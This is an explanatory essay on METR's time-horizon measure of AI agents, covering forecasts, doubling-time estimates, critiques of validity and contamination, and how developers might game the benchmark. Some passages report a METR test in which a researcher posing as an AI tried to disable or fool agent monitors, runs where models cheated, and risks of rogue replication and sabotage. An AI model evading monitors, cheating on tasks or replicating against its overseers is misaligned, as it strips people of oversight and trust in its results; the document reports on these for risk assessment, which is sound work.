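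METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for the model, in line with the trend and up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. It then looked for ways it might have underestimated the model. Counting runs where the model cheated as successes raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes. Separately, leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Neither change affected METR's conclusion.

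To make the forecast, METR resampled its data many times, each time estimating both the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models. It moved the starting point back by about two months in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the estimates for each future date, which gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours.

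METR then asked what a model with a 20-hour horizon could do. It would still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a video game just by playing it. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be about a quarter as long, so it would often fail at day-long tasks. To speed up researchers tenfold, it would have to do nearly all the engineering with hardly any supervision. If checking and correcting its code took more than a tenth of the time saved, the gain would be less than tenfold. Rogue replication would require reliable work against opponents such as fraud investigators and the police.

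METR therefore considered a horizon of 20 hours too low for catastrophic risk by either route, but it did not say at what horizon the danger would begin. The argument also depends on agents being less capable in practice than their horizons suggest. METR's evidence was that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a party, and that experienced programmers had gained little or nothing from AI tools in its early-2025 experiment.

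METR acknowledged that it had been making forecasts for only about eight months, and that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. It also relied, without checking independently, on OpenAI's statements that no evidence contradicted METR's results and that METR's assumptions for the 20-hour limit were reasonable. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

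Measurement uncertainty soon limited this method. Three months later, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours. A worst case calculated the same way from that model would have been far above 20 hours, so METR could no longer have used it to rule out danger.

### Reviews, company frameworks and governments

In 2026 METR relied more on other kinds of evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, lists the model's horizon as one piece of evidence among several. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. In one test, a METR researcher stood in for an AI model and tried to disable or fool the systems that monitor agents. METR (2026) reported in June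 that the researcher managed it with modest effort, but that monitors able to read the researcher's notes as well would have noticed almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, which a time horizon could not have shown.

Limited capability is still central to the case that a model is safe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They did not think the company's safeguards or alignment training would have justified that conclusion, and they called its report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the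 right to veto it but removed nothing. A conclusion based on limited capability stops holding as models improve, so someone has to keep estimating how capable they are and how quickly that is changing.

METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 claim that there was very little risk from its models automating R&D, and judged that the company had not supported it adequately. The best evidence about such automation is inside the companies, and outsiders may never see it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the assessors extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Time horizons are much less direct evidence, but the results are public. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) offered METR's newest measurements as evidence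 on the same question in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

No law, code of practice or company safety framework appears to name a time horizon as a threshold. Many developers have promised to base their safeguards on what their models can do, and Kwa and colleagues presented their work as a contribution to that. But the companies define their thresholds in other terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, includes a revised threshold for automating AI R&D, an ability that a software time horizon measures only indirectly. Legislators have often based thresholds on training compute, as the European Union did in its AI Act.

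Governments may still take notice of the chart. Fox calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI capabilities and risks, and says a policymaker with time for only one indicator should arguably choose this one. He advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the latest figure, which is good advice only if the slope keeps predicting what later models can do.

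## How well has the trend predicted later models?

Time horizons have kept growing roughly exponentially since March 2025, as METR's first trend line implied, but almost twice as fast. Kwa and colleagues expected the best models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. At the growth rate METR estimated in November 2026, they would reach it around June 2027.

### The 2025 forecast and the first models to test it

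Counting back from 167 hours in mid-2029, with the horizon halving every 207 days, the trend gives about 50 minutes in February 2025, 1 hour 25 minutes in August 2025 and a little over two and a half hours in February 2026. The best models exceeded those figures by a growing margin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. GPT-5 had 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had about 12 hours in February 2026, a level the trend would not have reached until spring 2027.

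METR also made more cautious forecasts. In November 2025, it put the worst case for OpenAI's models at a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Opus 4.6 came close to that two months early. This did not strictly contradict the forecast, because Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model and METR measured it on TH1.1, which tends to give strong models longer horizons than TH1. Still, METR had expected models to exceed the worst-case level only 2.5% of the time.

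Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the 2024–2025 trend to forecast a one-month horizon around mid-2027. They trusted this forecast less than their other one, but it has been the better of the two so far.

Some people expected even faster growth and were wrong in the short run. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisited an argument he had found fairly compelling, that developers would greatly scale up reinforcement learning and make very fast progress on programming tasks that are easy to verify. That might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but the best model's horizon was little more than a quarter of that. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, against 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

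The estimated growth rate rose again when METR moved to TH1.1 in January 2026. The estimated doubling time shortened for models since 2023, and fell from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024 (METR, 2026).

| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, March 2025, models since 2019 | 6.8 | 5.5–7.9 | 3.4-fold |
| TH1, models since 2023 | 5.4 | 4.2–6.9 | 4.6-fold |
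| TH1.1, models since 2023 | 4.3 | 3.5–5.3 | 6.9-fold |
| TH1, models since 2024 | 3.6 | not given | 10-fold |
| TH1.1, models since 2024 | 2.9 | not given | 17-fold |
| TH1.1 and TH2 combined, November 2026 | 3.6 | 2.1–4.9 | 10-fold |

On the old suite, TH1, the evidence for a faster trend since 2023 was weak because the interval just included the original doubling time of 6.8 months. The interval for the new suite, TH1.1, excludes it. METR noted that the TH1.1 figure lies within TH1's interval, but added that this is less reassuring than it sounds. The intervals show how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. The drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days is therefore quite large for a partial change of tasks, and some of the apparent speed-up may come from the suite and not from the models.

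### Cotra's forecast and the saturated suite

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5, which could do about half of the software tasks that take people five hours. The long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised that to 24 because recent growth might have been faster.

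Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR measured its time horizon at about 12 hours. In March Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Growing from 12 hours to 100 in ten months would take about three doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

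She used both the 12-hour estimate, whose interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and a count of individual tasks. METR's data had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

This count also shows why the estimate was so uncertain. To locate a horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks around that length and longer, but only 31 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people eight hours or more, and very few take 16 hours or more. As a rough illustration, suppose all 31 take people 12 hours and success falls with task length as gradually as in the earlier o3 example. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then pass about 17 of them, a model with a 32-hour horizon about 22, and a model with a 64-hour horizon about 25. Each doubling of the horizon adds only three to five successes, and luck in the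 choice of tasks can easily produce a difference of two or three.

METR published TH1.1 at the end of January, and in its progress report for December to February it already called the new suite "nearly saturated". In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and posted its warning about horizons above 16 hours.

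By mid-2026, the chart also lacked horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, and METR warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. METR had limited staff and gave priority to tests that helped it judge the risks of AI acting autonomously. If one of the missing models was the best of its time, the trend line is missing a data point.

### The November 2026 estimate

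METR published TH2, which has much longer tasks, on 20 November 2026. Using TH1.1 and TH2 together, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months), or about tenfold growth a year. If that trend continues, the horizon would reach 200 hours in July 2027. The estimate applies to verifiable tasks, not to work that calls for judgment.

The new interval for the doubling time, 2.1 to 4.9 months, does not overlap the original one, 5.5 to 7.9 months, so the slowdown to the old rate that some people expected has not happened. But the new interval is wide enough to include growth in horizons from about fivefold to about fiftyfold a year.

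For the trend line to reach 200 hours in mid-July 2027, it must be at about 45 hours in November 2026, which leaves a little over two doublings. If that starting level is right, the line would reach 200 hours in early April 2027 with a doubling time of 2.1 months and in early October with one of 4.9 months, a range of about six months. An error in the starting level matters about as much. If the true level in November were half as high, the central date would be 3.6 months later, at the end of October.

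The two dates are close together because the target is near. For a target five doublings further on, at 6,400 hours, the fast and slow ends of the interval would give dates about 20 months apart.

The same line gives a time horizon of a little under 60 hours for the end of 2026, which is above the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and below her March guess of 100. Her January forecast was therefore too low, as she said, and her March guess may prove too high, though a single strong model can be well above the line. The comparison is rough because METR calculated the line partly on tasks that did not exist when she made her guesses. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that extrapolated horizons far exceed what OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work.

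### Why did growth speed up?

Whether the trend will continue until July 2027 depends partly on why growth sped up. A one-time boost from a new training method would wear off, while AI that speeds up AI research could make growth even faster.

The faster growth started around 2024, as developers began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train models to reason. If reinforcement learning is the cause, progress should have sped up most on tasks whose results can be checked. That fits Epoch AI's finding that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It cautioned that it had only about a year of data on that benchmark from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

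Developers could increase reinforcement learning quickly because it started as a small part of training. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for it can increase that tenfold without needing much more computing power overall. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total does. If this explanation is right, the doubling time should lengthen again at some point, though nothing in the November estimate points to that yet. The timing also doesn't fit the explanation neatly, since ryan_greenblatt noted in August 2025 that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps.

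Increases in training compute explain why time horizons have grown, but they explain less well why the growth sped up. Training compute has risen 10,000-fold since GPT-2, or more than fourfold a year, and that rise was already under way when horizons were doubling every seven months. To speed up the growth, developers would have had to add computing power faster than before or get more out of it. By August 2025 several companies had trained models, including GPT-5, with far more computing power than GPT-4, and ryan_greenblatt saw no very large jump from them.

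The evidence that AI itself is speeding up AI research comes mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in early November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current speed-up was due to AI. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

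METR used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. The index isn't measured in human time, so a doubling of progress on it does not directly give a doubling time for horizons. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

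Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster researchers would have to be for progress to double in speed. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", improvements in methods that let developers get more from the same hardware. If hardware and methods used to contribute equally, and hardware keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times.

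Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally in a standard economic model of production, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raised her estimate of the required speed-up to about tenfold, because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. Both figures are very uncertain. The required speed-up would be larger if labour mattered less than computing power.

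Other evidence suggests that AI tools are helping, though less dramatically. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concluded from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in METR's early-2025 experiment, but newer tools sped them up materially in a follow-up. METR thought the real gain was probably larger than in its raw data, because some programmers refused to do tasks they expected AI to speed up unless they could use it.

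AI-driven research can't explain why horizons grew faster in 2024 and most of 2025, because the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic began only in October 2025. Reinforcement learning fits that earlier period better. For the most recent year, the assessment is the strongest evidence for AI-driven research, but horizon growth doesn't clearly show its effect. If growth had become twice as fast as in 2024–2025, the doubling time would now be under two months, just below METR's interval. This isn't decisive evidence against such a speed-up, because the November estimate covers public models from all developers, probably including some from before October 2025, and Anthropic may be ahead of the others.

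The choice of explanation greatly affects forecasts. Before the assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of Lifland's team who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Within days of the assessment's publication, everyone on the team forecast that this would happen in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Extending the horizon line at a constant rate would miss such an acceleration.

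### Which curve fits?

Even if the causes of the trend stay the same, the data do not show which curve it follows. In February 2026 Moss fitted four reasonable curves to the TH1.1 data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He used a Bayesian version of item response theory, a statistical method for school tests that resembles METR's own procedure. The four curves fitted the data equally well but forecast very different dates. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them.

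Suppose three time-horizon curves all start at 12 hours in February 2026, with a first doubling that takes 4.3 months. On the first curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second, every doubling takes the same time, and on the third, each takes 10% more. The curves reach one working month in April, June and September 2027, respectively, and five working years (10,000 hours) in mid-2028, mid-2029 and mid-2031. A few data points scattered by a factor of two around the early part of these curves would not be enough to tell them apart.

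METR defends its exponential trend, a straight line on a log scale, partly because linear and hyperbolic growth fitted the past data badly. It also rejected a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it also means the data cannot rule one out. Moss's objection therefore stands for long-range forecasts, but it matters much less for the next few doublings, because curves that fit the same past data usually stay close for a while.

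Moss also concluded that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. In January 2026 METR had already called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and said that a more flexible curve would be better. Anyone forecasting when AI will do a type of work reliably should be more careful with the 80% trend than with the 50% one.

Errors in the human completion times are another weakness. In the reanalysis that ErnestScribbler published on 29 November 2026, these errors changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10% but could change the estimated horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

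When these results are applied to the November estimate, the error in the level moves the forecast date more than the error in the doubling time. A 10% change in the doubling time moves the date for a 200-hour time horizon by less than a month. An error in the level by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, moves the date by more than four months, to March or November 2027 depending on its direction. At the original growth rate, the same error would have moved a date by about eight months, so faster growth makes forecast dates less sensitive to errors in the level.

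Nobody outside METR has been able to test whether it gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the newest models' horizons are too low relative to those of older models, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimates. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

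## Does human working time show how hard a task is for an AI?

Extrapolating the time horizon is useful only if the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a number measures the ability people take it to measure. For the horizon to be valid, AI agents must succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and this relationship must be similar all along the scale, so that growth from 3 minutes to 30 means about as much progress as growth from 30 minutes to five hours.

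On METR's own tasks, human time predicts AI success fairly well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate. Some of the rest comes from other features of the tasks, since different models tended to deviate on the same tasks, and in the same direction, from the success rate expected for the task's length.

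### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the relationship is the same along the whole scale. They reanalysed METR's public results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape instead:

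log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, α is the AI's ability, and β is a slope that all the AIs share. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian modelled *f* as a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that it never slope downwards. In a second version, each task had its own difficulty, scattered around the curve.

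They fitted these models on about four fifths of the task families at a time and predicted the results on the rest. Both versions did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, although for most individual AIs the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. On METR's chart, the distance from 3 minutes to 30 is the same as from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases. But an AI that succeeds at half of all 3-minute tasks also succeeds at nearly half of the 30-minute ones, so a small improvement raises its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Raising it from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement.

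One possible cause is that METR's contractors spent time reading instructions on short tasks, which made the tasks take longer without making them harder for an AI.

The flat stretch mainly affects the earlier part of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ most from METR's for six AIs from around GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's published confidence intervals. The two methods give almost the same results for the strongest AIs.

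The curve's shape beyond a day matters more for forecasts, but Nguyen and Fithian had almost no data there. They warn that it could be unusually flat or steep in that range too, and that a check based on a straight line would miss this. A flat stretch would make horizons rise sharply with little gain in ability, while a steep one would make them stall even as models kept improving. METR's TH2, published the following month, extends into this range.

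### Is the chart measuring ability?

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores, α, without converting them into human time. After they rescaled the scores with two constants chosen for the best fit, the plot was almost identical to METR's, with an R² of 0.996 on a logarithmic scale (1 would be a perfect match). The scores matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did.

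They think this happened because METR fits a straight line to an agent's results on tasks of every length. The flat stretch covers only a small part of the scale, so it barely affects the fit. METR's published number therefore mostly reflects how well an agent does across the whole suite. If so, the steady trend can be evidence of growing ability even where "human time" is the wrong name for what the chart shows. But an agent with a published horizon of ten minutes may not succeed on half of ten-minute tasks.

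The match is a little less remarkable than 0.996 suggests, because both sets of numbers come from the same runs and the horizons differ by a factor of up to several thousand. The ability measured is also limited to METR's tasks.

An ability score has no natural unit, which makes it harder to say how fast AI is improving. Ability rises in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the growth becomes exponential only when it is converted into hours. Some critics argue that the exponential comes from how long people take, since a slightly harder problem can take a person several times as long. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponentially growing horizons. Taking the hours literally also leads to the odd conclusion that a single update, from Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of almost five hours to Opus 4.6 with one of about 12, added more capability than all previous AI research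 put together.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is less critical of METR's measure and counts it among the "natural" metrics, which estimate a real-world quantity directly. Hours of work are a real quantity, but twice the hours doesn't necessarily mean twice the capability. METR warned in January 2026 that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. This doesn't affect a forecast of when the horizon will reach 200 hours, but it does affect what reaching 200 hours would imply about capability and automation.

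Critics also suspect that the suite caused part of the speed-up around 2024. TH1 and TH1.1 combine single-step tasks of a few seconds with much longer tasks that need many steps. Small gains in reliability compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and at 98% per step it does so 67% of the time. Longer tasks may therefore show larger differences between models, and steady progress would look faster once models had mastered the short ones.

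Kwa and colleagues did find a shorter doubling time, 172 days instead of 207, when they left out the very short tasks and used only models since 2023, but the difference was within the margin of error. The explanation also doesn't account for the even faster growth after 2024, when the best models could already do much longer tasks.

### Messy tasks and people who know the code

A task's difficulty depends on more than its length. METR checked its longer tasks for 16 features of messiness. The average task had 3.2 of them, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

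Among tasks of the same length, each extra messiness feature lowered the agents' success rate by about eight percentage points. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This is good evidence that messiness hadn't slowed the trend within METR's suite, but weak evidence about work as messy as a research paper, because the suite contains nothing like it. Kwa and colleagues also chose features they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the list may work less well for later models.

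Witkin's January 2026 critique, *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and says this should arguably have been METR's main result. But the messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the low success rates are partly due to length. The 30% figure also measures the level of ability, whereas METR's main claim is about growth.

A change that makes a task harder for people can make it easier for an AI, as METR found in an experiment on a single task. The task was to find a fact in a collection of research papers. METR gave the files and folders meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People's time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but so did the success rate of OpenAI's o1, from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned an "AR report". o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing because the file was called "ARA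 report", and guessed. The vaguer question led it to search more widely.

Comparing METR's contractors with the maintainers of its software raises a similar problem. One fix involved adding simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and three AI models failed at it in all of about 30 attempts. The models' failure is much less surprising if the task's difficulty is judged by the contractor's time instead of the maintainer's.

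However, contractors and models struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. If the contractors' times predicted the models' success partly by coincidence, they may stop doing so once models get better at handling large codebases.

### Other kinds of work, and people as graders

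Human time predicts AI success much less well in some other fields. METR applied its method to several in July 2025. On video-understanding tasks, human time hardly predicted success, and according to Nguyen and Fithian, METR itself concluded that the time horizon was not a sound measure there. This is a more serious problem than the very short horizons METR found for work on a computer screen, which can still be valid measurements. A horizon means little if agents do about as well on long tasks as on short ones.

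METR also mentions a puzzling result from software, the field its measure was designed for. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid. Price should roughly track an engineer's hours, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), from a research group at MIT, ran the largest test outside METR's fields. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations that had a substantial written part and where AI might save time. They had 41 AI models produce answers and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience in the relevant jobs. The raters estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether a manager would accept the answer without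 changes.

Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate only from 60% to about 53%. With the slope they calculated from METR's data, the same increase would lower it to about 34%. In roughly half of the occupation groups, including law and healthcare, they found no statistically significant relationship between task length and success.

A flat curve also makes the horizon a misleading measure of progress. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to a little over 70%. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the horizon doubled every 2.7 months over this period, which would make it almost 50 times longer after 15 months. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate, because a small gain in it can produce a very large jump in the horizon.

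Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons why their curve is flatter than METR's. METR's suite includes tasks that take only a few seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones flattened its curve only slightly. Errors in the estimated times could also flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think the kind of task matters more, because METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer and theirs often don't.

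The field of work alone can't explain the flat curve, because the curve was nearly as flat in their group of computing and mathematical occupations as in the whole sample. The format of the tests is a more likely cause. Each task had to fit into a single prompt, and the models were told to answer in no more than 700 words, without opening files or running programs. A job that would take a programmer 20 hours thus became a short piece of writing, which a rater could accept without noticing faults that a test of working software would expose.

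Human grading errors can make the relationship between task length and success look weaker than it is. If graders make random mistakes, they fail some good answers and pass some bad ones, which brings the measured success rates on easy and hard tasks closer together. When people scored the fixes to METR's own software by hand, scores from different maintainers had correlations of 0.88 to 0.91, and scores from different contractors only 0.5 to 0.6. Mertens and colleagues think this kind of noise is unlikely to have biased their results much.

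But METR acknowledges that automatic scoring also makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for judgment. No study has yet used both kinds of grader on the same long tasks at a large enough scale to show how much of the difference comes from the scoring.

### Are the human times good enough?

Witkin's strongest objections are about the people whose times METR used. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and he estimates it had only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most would have earned more by working slowly. Witkin also matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite to an earlier paper and found that 11 contained tasks with public solutions, which models might have memorised. He concludes that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions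 from the benchmark.

That conclusion goes too far. ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis found that uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, while Witkin had expected an enormous effect. When METR left out its public tasks, most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, although some of the remaining tasks may also have solutions online.

Witkin disputes the usual defence that errors in human times shift every horizon equally. He argues that specialists would finish the long tasks much faster but could hardly speed up the very short ones, so the horizon would grow more slowly if it were based on specialists' times.

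METR's limited data suggest the opposite for tasks between a few minutes and a few hours. METR timed its contractors on six repairs from SWE-bench Verified, where the time estimates assume an engineer who knows the code. Four repairs that METR had counted as 3.9 minutes each took the contractors 33 minutes on average, while two that it had counted as 120 minutes took them 132. Knowing the code seems to shorten easy tasks far more than hard ones, which would make the trend steeper, but the direction of the error is uncertain with so few repairs.

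In its January note, METR concedes many of the critics' points, including that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a quarter. It still defends the growth rate because task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the doubling time.

This defence works better for the long-run trend than for the recent one. The long-run trend covers a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks threefold relative to the shortest, the true doubling time would be about 14% longer than its estimate. The rise from GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is only about seven and a half doublings, so the same error would make the true doubling time about 27% longer.

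## Are AI developers aiming at the number?

Even if METR measured perfectly how long its tasks take humans, a model's time horizon would depend on what the model had practised. People who say that developers target METR's number may mean that developers train on METR's own tasks, train on similar tasks, or simply want models that can do longer jobs. Nobody has shown publicly that a developer deliberately trained on METR's tasks. Developers do train on similar work, but they started before METR published its chart and would have good reasons to do so without it. They also want their models to handle longer tasks, and Anthropic quotes METR's figures as evidence of progress, but no developer appears to have announced a particular horizon as a goal.

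### Training on METR's own tasks

METR's main protection is keeping tasks secret. Whoever runs a model receives the text of every task the model attempts, so METR requires providers to keep no copy of its private tasks. When METR tests a proprietary model, the provider is usually the developer, and outsiders have to trust it to comply. METR also tries not to tune its own methods to the test, so its staff choose a scaffold using practice tasks that are separate from those that determine the horizon.

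Keeping a task secret doesn't help if its solution was already online. Witkin points out that, according to METR, about 34% of the tasks in HCAST (64 tasks) have public solutions. HCAST is the source of most of METR's longer tasks, but he could not tell exactly how many of the 64 METR had used in TH1. Of the 35 task families he could match, 11 had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public but the solutions were not.

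Developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, so task solutions may end up in the training data by accident, which is called contamination. Witkin thinks the public solutions are almost certainly in the training data. This is plausible, but a model does not necessarily memorize a solution that appeared once among trillions of words.

Contamination would make the horizons too long. It would also make the trend too steep, because solutions that reach the web usually stay there, giving newer models more chances to see them. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* tested this by refitting the trend according to how private each task was. The analysis used only HCAST tasks and had to leave out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which had never succeeded on a fully private task. One version gave a forecast date of 2039, far later than METR's.

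A METR researcher replied that the filter had probably caused most of this difference by removing the easiest tasks. Every task under a minute comes from METR's own set, outside HCAST, and most of those would count as fully private. The reply is persuasive because a line fitted without the easy tasks and early models covers only a small part of the original range. When METR later dropped only the public tasks as a check, most horizons barely changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the exception.

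SWE-bench Verified, the public benchmark of software repairs, had a much worse problem. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and stopped using it 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes flawed tests and growing contamination, and discusses GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The benchmark's tasks were all public, so METR's mostly private suite should be less affected. The case shows that a benchmark can become contaminated for several companies' models without any evidence that one of the companies did it on purpose.

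### Training on tasks like METR's

A developer can prepare for METR's test without METR's files, because the paper that introduced HCAST describes each task and lists the tasks by estimated length. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December 2025, pointed out that a developer would have to prepare for only a few tasks. For much of 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and TH1 had only 14 tasks of that length. Most of the HCAST tasks in roughly that range are cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering.

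According to the post, a developer could generate exercises on the same subjects or buy them from training-data suppliers such as Scale, Mercor and Surge. Each of the 14 tasks accounts for about seven percentage points of the success rate in that range, so a little extra training could make a visible difference. The writer did not accuse anyone of doing this to raise a METR score, and thought developers probably had other reasons to train on these subjects.

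There is good evidence that AI developers train on tasks like METR's. The post cites OpenAI's statements that it specifically targeted the abilities these tasks require in its Codex models, which specialise in programming. Developers are also drawn to such tasks because reinforcement learning needs exercises that a program can check.

Anthropic sometimes tests its models on tasks very similar to those in METR's suite. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 essay on how AI is speeding up its research, describes a test the company runs on every new model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to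 make it four times as fast.

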